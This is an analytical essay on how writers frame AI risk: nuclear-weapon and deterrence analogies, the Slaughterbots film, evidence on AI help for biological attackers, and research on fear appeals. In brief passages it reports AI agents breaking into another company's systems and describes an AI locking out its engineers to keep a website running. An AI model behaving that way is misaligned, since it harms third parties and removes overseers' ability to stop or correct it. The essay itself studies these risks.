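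Restricting AI means giving up more than restricting nuclear weapons does, because AI also has civilian uses. A country that gives up its warheads loses nothing that its citizens use at home or at work, whereas a limit on AI may also affect a chemist who uses it to design medicines. Nuclear power is a better comparison, because the same fuel cycle can supply electricity or bombs and inspectors have to tell the two uses apart. That is much harder with AI when the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist make a pathogen.

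Chips are the closest AI equivalent of uranium. A company needs very large numbers of them to train a leading model, and few firms can make them, so governments have something physical to count and restrict. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear inspections and concluded that checks on AI might be manageable if inspectors focused on hardware and governments prepared early. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

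The comparison also fails once training is over, because the product is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied without removing the original. A thief can share the weights with a thousand other people the same day, which is impossible with a stolen warhead. Anyone with the weights would still need chips to run the model, and a large number of chips to run many copies at once, so restrictions on hardware would still be partly effective.

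Other countries can detect an underground nuclear test by measuring its tremor. They can see a large data centre from the air, but not how capable the model inside it is. This difference matters for treaties, because each side would want to know what the other has. It also matters for persuading the public, who saw photographs of the mushroom cloud, because most people will never read the report a company publishes when it discovers a dangerous ability in its model.

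The difference in control is the most serious for anyone worried about existential risk from AI. Nuclear weapons have no goals or plans of their own. They are dangerous because their owners might use them, either deliberately or by mistake after misreading a radar screen. A reader who pictures AI as a bomb will therefore ask who controls it, and will worry a little less if the answer is a government they trust. Yudkowsky and others who fear loss of control are warning that people may not be able to control AI at all, even if they run that government.

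Hatz argues that these differences don't make the comparison useless. For instance, scholars have learned a good deal from asking why an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency might not work for AI. This is a sound defence of using the comparison in research, because a scholar has thirty pages to explain where it fails. The defence is weaker for the physicist's op-ed headlined "AI is the new atom bomb", because it has only about 800 words and many readers will see just the headline.

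### The arms-race objection

Advocates of restraint have reason to avoid calling AI a weapon, because governments want weapons. A minister who hears that AI is as powerful as the atomic bomb might decide to regulate it, but might also decide that the country must have it before its rivals do.

The physicist Leó Szilárd ran into this problem with the atomic bomb. He saw before most of his colleagues that a bomb was possible, urged them to keep their fission research secret and warned policymakers about the danger. Hatz cites a study by the researcher Katja Grace, who found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. His most famous warning, a 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, helped start the American bomb programme. Szilárd wanted the government to act because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the letter is still an uncomfortable precedent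 for people who want governments to hold back.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes broad agreement between Democrats and Republicans that competition with China over AI resembles the Cold War. However, most of the scholars Hatz reviewed accept the term "arms race" only for military uses of AI, not for the whole competition, because most of AI isn't a weapon.

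Believing there is a race could be dangerous even if everyone in it cares about safety. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is particularly high when the competitors are close together. This is only a model, but it is a reason to worry about language that makes two governments feel they are nearly tied.

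Supporters of the comparison reply that nuclear history includes cooperation as well as competition. Hendrycks said in 2023 that the world had successfully worked together to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should do the same with AI. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive. The American Baruch Plan, for example, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Campaigners can cite the plan to show that a worldwide ban on superintelligence isn't too strange to discuss.

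But the plan failed. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons. Someone who mainly fears misuse of AI might also accept racing first and agreeing on limits later. But if the first uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, an agreement after the race would come too late.

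A better answer to the objection that the comparison encourages a race is to compare AI to nuclear war, as the signatories of the 2023 statement did, because governments want to be the first to have a weapon but not the first to have a nuclear war. They also have a reason to race only if the winner can control the AI it builds, so a writer who explains loss of control before mentioning anything nuclear gives readers less cause to want their own country to hurry. This explanation takes space, and an editor may still mention nuclear weapons in the headline.

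The objection is also a prediction about governments, and it may exaggerate campaigners' influence. States had strong commercial and military reasons to compete over AI before anyone wrote an op-ed comparing it to the atomic bomb. Another article might strengthen a belief officials already hold, but it would be hard to show that it did.

### From the bomb to deterrence

In early 2025 Hendrycks used nuclear history to argue for deterrence rather than a ban. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They started from mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could still destroy the other after being hit. Their version for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build superintelligence and dominate the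 rest, its rivals will sabotage the project, and expecting this should discourage states from trying.

The paper covers all three meanings of "AI is a weapon". It warns about terrorists, states with overwhelming new weapons, and systems that escape human control. It also calls for restricting the spread of chips and dangerous models, and for keeping the United States competitive.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has set out the logic step by step. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the rival, and gives his own probability for each step:

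- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months. It might begin with cyberattacks on data centres and go as far as missile strikes (about 60%).
- If both of those hold, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a one-in-four chance that threats and sabotage will slow AI by six months or more. These are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the steps as largely independent, although he points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back. Even if all three steps hold, the immediate result is a delay. A longer slowdown would require an agreement, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

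In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the nuclear precedent applies to AI. They list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Each side knew which act would trigger a response, could see an attack coming and could tell who had launched it. Its weapons would probably survive a first strike, would almost certainly get through, and would not launch themselves. Everyone also understood all of this. They judge that AI lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and that the other three conditions are uncertain.

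Unlike a missile launch, AI development offers no clear trigger for an attack. A company adds computing power gradually, and each month looks much like the last, so China would struggle to decide when to attack. It might act too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over a system that posed little threat if it attacked early.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the parallel with nuclear deterrence is "pedagogical", meaning that they used it to explain the idea and don't rest the argument on it. MAIM relies on attacking a project before it succeeds, so nobody has to survive a first strike or retaliate. The saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable either, because a state that expects sabotage will be cautious whoever carries it out. They suggest setting the trigger at the point where a large number of AI systems design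 their successors without people. They add that threats can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how devastating it would have to be.

They are right that some of the seven conditions don't apply to their proposal. But if the proposal doesn't work like nuclear deterrence, the long record of nuclear peace provides little evidence about whether it would succeed. Their preferred example is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons, and attacking a country that has them would be far riskier.

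Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND makes the same point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first official policy. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides watching for an ambiguous moment of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed steps of escalation, talks and inspections would reduce them. Talks and inspections plausibly would, but governments could hold those without threatening each other's data centres.

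MAIM also makes it harder to protect AI from thieves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies made their projects resistant to cyberattack, rivals who still wanted to stop them would have to threaten missile strikes. Delaney therefore lists weaker-than-maximum cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. But a writer who warns that terrorists could steal a model will want the strongest security available, so two writers who both call AI a weapon could ask the same company for opposite things.

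*Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, a LessWrong post that favors a ban, criticizes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for accepting sabotage and physical attacks as the default while dismissing a moratorium as "aspirational". The post has a point, because a deterrence regime would also last only if states cooperated. But a ban needs enforcement, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in his sentence about airstrikes, so the two proposals may be more similar than they look.

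RAND has since published another strategy inspired by the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disable and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. People have now used the same history to support a ban, a threat of sabotage and a plan to withstand whatever happens. Campaigners who compare AI to nuclear weapons therefore can't count on readers to draw the same policy conclusion they do.

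### Nuclear winter

Stanford security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think campaigners compared AI to the wrong nuclear danger. Their article *Today's AI Threat* appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nine months after the extinction statement. They argue that comparisons with nuclear war make people think of a sudden explosion that either happens or doesn't. They say this all-or-nothing thinking dates from the early Cold War and drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race.

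Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack would rather compare AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight and harvests fail even in countries that no missile hit. The harm spreads through systems that people depend on, and nobody can say exactly where it will end. They see something similar in AI-powered disinformation, social media that polarises its users, and fake images and recordings that make people doubt what they see. A government that accepts their comparison would start dealing with these problems now instead of watching for a single catastrophe.

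Mazarr's argument gives their view some support, although it is about the balance of power between states. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and thinks the main danger is a growing number of separate attacks and accidents. He accepts, however, that some of these could be extremely serious.

The best answer is to accept that AI can cause gradual harms but dispute that it can cause only gradual ones. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that once AI systems do AI research on their own, a small lead could become an enormous one within months or years. Voters and lawmakers can notice that a social network is making people angry and respond, even if slowly. But if an AI system escapes human control for good, nobody can correct the mistake. It is uncertain whether progress will speed up in this way, but a slow start doesn't rule it out.

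Nuclear winter is also a less reassuring comparison than it may sound. It could starve billions of people, and it would begin with a decision to launch, so preventing it would still mean trying to prevent the war. Harm from AI might likewise spread gradually for years after a single decision to build or release a system, and people might learn too late which decision caused it.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack wrote in early 2024 about "artificial un-intelligence", a phrase that fits less well now. The agent that found so many security holes in the competition Bengio and colleagues describe is dangerous because it is competent. But Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's criticism of the mushroom cloud image does not depend on the phrase, because a reader who is waiting for an explosion may not recognise a slower disaster.

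### Products, species and pandemics

Daniel Drezner, who studies international politics, notes in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that history contains very few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so people looking for a comparison use whatever comes to mind most easily, which is often *The Terminator*. If a writer doesn't offer a comparison, readers will probably think of that film.

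The most ordinary alternative is to compare AI to an unsafe product, such as a dangerous pill, which people wouldn't want their country to race to sell. The EU's AI Act draws on product-safety law, as Hatz notes. Nuclear power is a stricter version of the comparison, because operators must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit, and some scholars want the same rule for AI developers. But thinking of AI as a product may lead readers to underestimate two problems. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car and compensate the people it injured, but it could do neither after an extinction, and a safety regulator in one country has no authority over a laboratory in another.

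Comparing AI to a new species, or to the aliens in the 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors, conveys loss of control far better. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Readers can follow this without knowing anything about computers. However, animals evolved to survive and reproduce, so the species comparison suggests that AI must have similar urges, which Wilson's friends and family found hard to believe. Both comparisons also make AI's arrival seem inevitable.

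The 2023 signatories mentioned pandemics before nuclear war, although the headlines left pandemics out. A virus copies itself, crosses borders and harms people whatever its origin, and all but the youngest readers remember COVID-19. Unfortunately, that memory may also lead readers to expect AI to do great damage and society to then recover. It encourages them to think more about preparing for an outbreak than about preventing one. Unlike a virus, AI is also useful to hundreds of millions of people.

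Drezner thinks the best real-world comparison may be gain-of-function research, which the pause letter also mentions. The scientists mean well, and the danger is that their altered pathogen gets out. This comparison covers accidents as well as misuse, and it points towards limits on the research itself. But a pathogen can't plan its escape, and few people would notice if the research stopped, whereas companies and their customers would lose a great deal if AI development stopped. Writers probably keep choosing the atomic bomb because it needs no explanation, while a newspaper writer would have to spend a paragraph explaining gain-of-function research.

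## Terrorists with AI, and AI as the attacker

In many public warnings, terrorists use AI as a weapon, which gives a small group the power to kill a great many people. In others, the AI system itself is the attacker, and it breaks into computers or escapes from the laboratory that built it. Writers sometimes switch between the two within a paragraph, although the first is about misuse and the second is about loss of control.

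### Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes from November 2017, is probably the best-known version of the terrorist story. In it, a chief executive presents a palm-sized drone on stage. The drone recognises faces, dodges attempts to stop it and carries an explosive charge, which it uses on a mannequin. The executive declares nuclear weapons obsolete, because $25 million will buy enough of his drones to kill half a city. Unknown people then get hold of the drones and use them to hunt down members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Stuart Russell appears as himself and warns viewers that the technology already exists.

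Russell started the project because he thought he and his colleagues were failing to explain autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he wrote a one-page outline, little of which survived. The Future of Life Institute funded the project, and the production company came up with the chief executive's presentation and created the drones on a computer.

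The film called for a ban on these weapons. Cussins (2017) reports in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Russell presented the film in Geneva in a week when more than 70 countries met there to discuss the subject. This request was much more specific than the one Russell and his co-authors had made in 2014, and some of the people who could grant it were in the city.

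Russell bases his argument for a ban on the number of drones an attacker could use. Someone has to fly each remotely piloted drone, so an attack with ten thousand of them needs ten thousand pilots. Without pilots, the only limit is how many drones the attacker can buy, or as Russell put it to Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". A terrorist with a few dozen drones could use human pilots. Only an attacker with tens of thousands needs them to be autonomous, and that many drones have to come from a factory, which a treaty can regulate. Russell compares this to chemical weapons. The recipes are easy to find, but countries have agreed not to mass-produce the weapons, and chemical companies have to check who places large orders.

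Military analysts were less impressed. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," Paul Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), but he thought it failed as an argument for a ban. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington.) According to a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he thought the plot needed four assumptions, which ranged from questionable to fanciful:

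- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody will have an effective defence against them;
- governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre was most scornful of the second assumption. The American government was already working on ways to jam and shoot down small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also said a ban would not prevent terrorists from building crude versions at home. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm, though he admitted he had no access to classified work.

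The political scientist Peter Lee, in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*, objected that terrorists don't need such a weapon. In Rwanda in 1994, killers used mainly machetes and garden tools to murder 850,000 people in three months, and terrorists in Europe have used ordinary vehicles. Steve Wright, who debated him in the same article, accepted that small arms would remain the main weapons of political violence for some time. He saw the film as a wake-up call, and pointed out that the landmine treaty had roughly halved casualties even though some countries never joined.

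The critics were right that the film fits poorly with the treaty it was made to promote. Russell's case for a treaty is about armies and factories, but the scenes viewers are likely to remember are about killers nobody can identify. A viewer who came away afraid of terrorists could reasonably ask why terrorists would obey a treaty. Russell had a good answer, that a treaty would keep the drones scarce, but he had to give it in interviews because it wasn't in the film.

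The film drew more than two million views within weeks, but its makers have not yet won the ban they wanted. In November 2026, countries at the UN talks agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular, and said that most countries supported work towards a treaty. The talks proceed by consensus, so a campaign can fail even if most governments support it.

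### The Aum Shinrikyo example

The killers in *Slaughterbots* are fictional, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, opens its discussion of malicious use with a real attack. In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult's leader preached that the end of the world was near.

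Most terrorists want something that mass extinction would make worthless, such as territory or the release of prisoners. Anyone who warns that AI could help someone kill millions therefore has to explain who would want to, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people have existed.

The terrorist story is easy to grasp because it has a culprit, a motive and a precedent, and a reader who has watched the news since 2001 can fill in most of the details. The writer doesn't have to explain how a machine comes to pursue a goal, because the goal belongs to a person.

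The cult is weaker evidence about what AI would change. It had a lot of money and recruited trained scientists, and it also tried to make biological weapons, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone. We can only guess whether AI would have made a difference. Someone worried about AI can say that a good model would have supplied the missing expertise. A sceptic can reply that scientists with money and several years still failed, so they probably lacked more than written advice.

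Aum Shinrikyo was also unusual. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions. The terrorism researchers Broekaret and Clarke criticise the conventional view that extremists nearly always adopt new technology faster than security services do. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington research institute, concludes that AI will probably strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by individuals and online propaganda, rather than create entirely new kinds of terrorism.

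Terrorists may still use AI. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects them to use AI-guided drones for small attacks on chosen victims within the next few years. Fishman, who formerly led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, argues that such groups can use less accurate weapons than an army would accept because they often care less about hitting the wrong person. He thinks these attacks get too little attention because security experts concentrate on rival states, while AI companies stress the dangers that make their technology look important to governments. He discloses a commercial interest of his own, since his company sells safety tools to AI developers.

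If he is right, *Slaughterbots* gets the weapon roughly right but the scale wrong. The scale matters in a warning about existential risk, because an attack that kills a dozen people, though terrible, doesn't bring humanity closer to extinction. Writers who want to describe a terrorist capable of killing millions therefore usually turn to biology, since a disease can spread without further help from the attacker.

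### What AI adds for a biological attacker

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best public test of the biological version, a randomised trial published in February as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to catch dangerous requests.

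Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. An op-ed writer who has never tried to use a chatbot in a laboratory may likewise overestimate how much it would help.

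However, so few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The group with AI also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat less likely to 2.6 times as likely. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

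Conditions in the trial also differed from those a terrorist would face. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention. But a terrorist could work for longer than eight weeks and would not be limited to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial. The funders were consulted on its design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main test in advance.

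In June 2026, Anthropic made a more worrying statement in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks. The company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, so outsiders have less to check than in a published trial. Anthropic has a reason to play down the danger of something it sells, and critics would say it also has a reason to make its models sound formidable.

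The two findings are compatible because they concern different people and different models. Hong and colleagues studied beginners using models from mid-2025, while Anthropic was writing about organisations with money and expertise, and a model released roughly a year later. Aum Shinrikyo had wealth and scientists, which puts it closer to the second case, so it is a poor example to use when warning about a teenager acting alone.

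An accurate op-ed could say: "One leading AI company says its model, without safeguards, could significantly help a well-funded group do harm. The evidence is less clear for beginners. In a trial with models from 2025, people using a chatbot were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than people using a search engine, though the trial was too small to be conclusive."

That is less frightening than "anyone can now make a plague", which neither source supports, but it is more useful to someone deciding what to ask for. Since Anthropic's statement is about the model without its safeguards, the obvious request is to keep the safeguards working and to stop anyone from stealing a copy and removing them. Models that anyone can download are harder to protect because, as Fishman points out, people can retrain them for harmful purposes and run them on their own machines, where no company monitors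 their use.

### When the AI system is the attacker

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, writers could easily say that AI had attacked someone. "Attacker" is a vivid word, and in one sense a fair one, because security engineers use it for anything that tries to break into a system. They have to fix the same vulnerabilities whether the attacker is a criminal or a program.

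General readers who see an AI system called an attacker will think it wants to hurt the victim or take something, as attackers usually do, and that it probably has a grudge or a cause. But an AI system can do the same damage while carrying out an instruction. If a burglar breaks down your door to rob you, and a courier breaks down your neighbour's because his employer told him to deliver the parcel whatever happened, the damage is the same. Locking up burglars won't stop the courier, who needs better instructions and an employer who can call him back.

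Calling the AI an "attacker" also leaves out most of what a reader would need to know to prevent a repeat: what the developers told the system to do, why training made it willing to go further than they intended, who gave it access to the internet, and why nobody stopped it in time. A company built the system and switched it on, but a headline about a "rogue AI" can make that company look like another victim of an outside intruder.

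Readers who find the idea of a hostile machine absurd may also reject a warning that doesn't depend on it. Before he made *Slaughterbots*, Russell met a very senior American defence official to discuss autonomous weapons. Russell told Crowder that the official assured him experts had found no risk of the weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But Russell had been trying to warn him about people using cheap weapons to kill on a huge scale. This is one man's memory of one meeting, but it suggests that a listener who has a familiar film in mind can completely miss the argument being made.

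Russell later told the journalist Fortson that he gives interviews only if the publication agrees not to illustrate them with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic from the man behind *Slaughterbots*. But the drones in the film have no wishes of their own, and they frighten people because they do what their owners want.

A writer can describe loss of control without giving the machine a personality. In the story about the website, for example, the AI system locks out its engineers to keep the site running, not because it hates them. The reader learns who gave the instruction, how the system went beyond it, and why arresting terrorists would not have helped.

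### What the terrorism story costs

Some readers who would stop at the word "superintelligence" will keep reading about terrorists. Someone who has worked in the police or the army already believes that dangerous people look for better weapons, so a writer only has to add that AI might be one. Framing AI around a belief the reader already holds is much easier to do in 800 words than persuading them of a new one.

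The drawback is that these readers also have firm ideas about what to do with a dangerous weapon. They may want developers to keep their research secret, the authorities to monitor what people ask chatbots, and the strongest models to be limited to approved users. Such measures could make misuse harder, but CSIS warns that AI-assisted counterterrorism often puts privacy and civil liberties at substantial risk. Restricting access would also leave the most powerful systems with a few companies and governments, which will worry anyone who distrusts them.

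Fishman's argument leads him to recommend clearer criminal laws, better protection for likely targets and closer monitoring of how people use models. He would restrict how people use AI but not how companies train it, and he wants democracies to preserve their technological lead without limiting core advances. This is a reasonable programme against terrorism, but a campaigner who fears superintelligence would object to most of what it leaves unrestricted, because training could produce a system that developers can't control.

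Some measures help with both dangers. Strong security makes it harder for terrorists to steal a model, and may also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Testing before release can reveal that a system gives dangerous advice or disobeys its operators. But secrecy can make loss of control more likely, since independent researchers can't find faults in a system they aren't allowed to examine.

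## Fear, hope and accuracy

A writer who describes terrorists with a man-made plague, or an AI system that locks out its engineers, is usually trying to frighten readers into acting. Psychologists call such a message a fear appeal. Most research on fear appeals comes from health, where campaigners have used them for decades to get people to stop smoking or go for cancer screening.

### Threat and efficacy

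The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, is one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals. In this model, a reader makes two judgements, one after the other.

She judges the threat first. As *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, an experiment with warning labels on sweets, explains, she asks how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect her personally. If it seems small, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and goes on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she could take it. Her reaction then depends on how the two judgements compare, according to *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, a study of the COVID-19 outbreak:

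- If efficacy outweighs the threat, she tries to control the danger and does what the message recommends.
- If the threat outweighs efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject or deny that she needs to do anything.

Suppose three people read the physicist's op-ed about AI and the atomic bomb. A sceptic thinks the danger is science fiction and stops reading. A frightened reader who trusts her senator calls his office. Her neighbour is equally frightened but thinks the companies will do whatever they like, so he decides that the physicist must be exaggerating. A more vivid description of the ruined city might get the sceptic's attention, but the model predicts that it would push the neighbour further into denial unless he also had a reason to believe that calling would make a difference.

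### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw it scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. This effect is modest but useful for a campaign that reaches millions.

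The results support only part of the model. Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but those without one did not backfire on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no evidence that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples had enough levels of fear to test this. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the review, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

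Telling readers that they can do something will probably make a frightening message more effective, but results varied a great deal between experiments. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, the effect of fear rose from 0.36 when efficacy was low to 1.71 when it was high, with more than 230 people in each comparison. But in a much smaller experiment on exercise, by Wurtele and Maddux, the frightening message with no efficacy statement did better than any of the three versions that had one.

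Other psychologists are much more sceptical of fear appeals. In *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014) argue that the experimental evidence counts against threatening health information. An earlier meta-analysis included only six experiments, those that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations.

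This dispute is partly about which outcomes to count. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score, but a message can change someone's attitude long before it changes her behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. For a writer who wants readers to call a senator, the six strict experiments may be a better guide than the larger average. Both meta-analyses support writing the same kind of article, one that makes the danger clear and gives readers something effective to do.

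### From smoking to superintelligence

Smokers already know that lung cancer exists, but many readers of an op-ed about superintelligence doubt that the danger is real. The message may therefore fail when readers first judge whether there is a threat, before they feel fear or consider whether they can do anything effective about it.

The remedy is different too. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk, whatever other smokers do, while a reader who calls her senator has to hope that the senator listens, that Congress passes a law, that the companies obey it and that other countries do something similar. Even a well-written statement about efficacy can't make calling a senator as direct a remedy as quitting smoking.

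More encouragingly for campaigners, fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people need to do only once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended a habit, such as regular exercise. Making a phone call or signing something is closer to getting a vaccination. But most of the experiments measured the effect within a day, and the average participant was about 23, so they can't show whether a warning would still matter to an older voter months later.

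A small experiment from 1965, which Tannenbaum and colleagues list under the name Powell, is closer to the choices AI campaigners face. It compared threats to the listener, his family and the nation. The threat to the family moved men's attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations, the threat to the nation had almost no effect, and the threat to the listener backfired. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so chance could explain much of this. Still, the results fit the instinct that led Yudkowsky to write about Nina's tooth and the Future of Life Institute to make an advertisement about children.

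### Do people turn away from reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction have a more basic problem, because people avoid being reminded that they will die. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death makes people anxious and that they cope by defending their self-esteem and their existing beliefs. In one experiment, judges set bail about nine times higher for a minor offence after answering two questions about their own deaths.

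Trippenbach and colleagues infer from this that a message as stark as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will catch people's attention, but that most of them will then dismiss it. They suggest that people already in AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it. Extinction also ranked last in their own message test, but the ranking doesn't show why.

The research they cite for the theory comes from other fields, including studies of advertising and of conversations about cancer care. A judge who sets a harsh bail is in a quite different situation from a newspaper reader who dismisses a warning about AI. Other researchers have also had trouble replicating several of the theory's core findings, and psychologists still disagree about how much of it is right.

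Fear-appeal research offers a more direct check, since 89 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis involved messages that used the word "death". Terror management theory predicts that mentioning death makes a message less effective if it asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning, and more effective if it recommends something that raises it, such as dieting. It also predicts that messages mentioning death work better after a delay, once people's immediate defences have subsided. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested all three predictions and found support for none. However, the messages in these studies concerned a death that the reader could help to avoid, which is less bleak than the death of everyone on Earth.

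There are at least two other explanations for why extinction warnings fail. Readers may not believe them, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely. Or readers may believe the warnings but feel helpless. Any of the three would explain why Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people search the internet for "AI extinction", but each calls for a different remedy. A campaigner should talk about something else if people can't bear to think about death, explain the warning better if they don't believe it, and give them something worthwhile to do if they feel helpless.

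Trippenbach and colleagues add two explanations that don't depend on death. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI systems will rapidly improve their successors feels unrealistic. People also engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Both are reasons to use familiar examples and explain more slowly, as one would to address disbelief.

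### The Day After

*The Day After*, an American television film from November 1983, depicts a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of people who survive the explosions. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilised the public, and say it affected both opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They cite a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak. If they are right, reminders of death don't always make audiences shut down.

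Influence on that scale is hard to prove. People chose whether to watch, so viewers may already have been more worried than other people. A large movement against nuclear weapons was also active by 1983, and the film's effect on policy would be hard to separate from the movement's.

Even if the film did work, Trippenbach and colleagues don't expect a film about AI to have the same effect. They explain in a footnote that nuclear war was not remote from human experience, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explains well why viewers in 1983 could imagine the danger, though most Americans had never seen their own town bombed.

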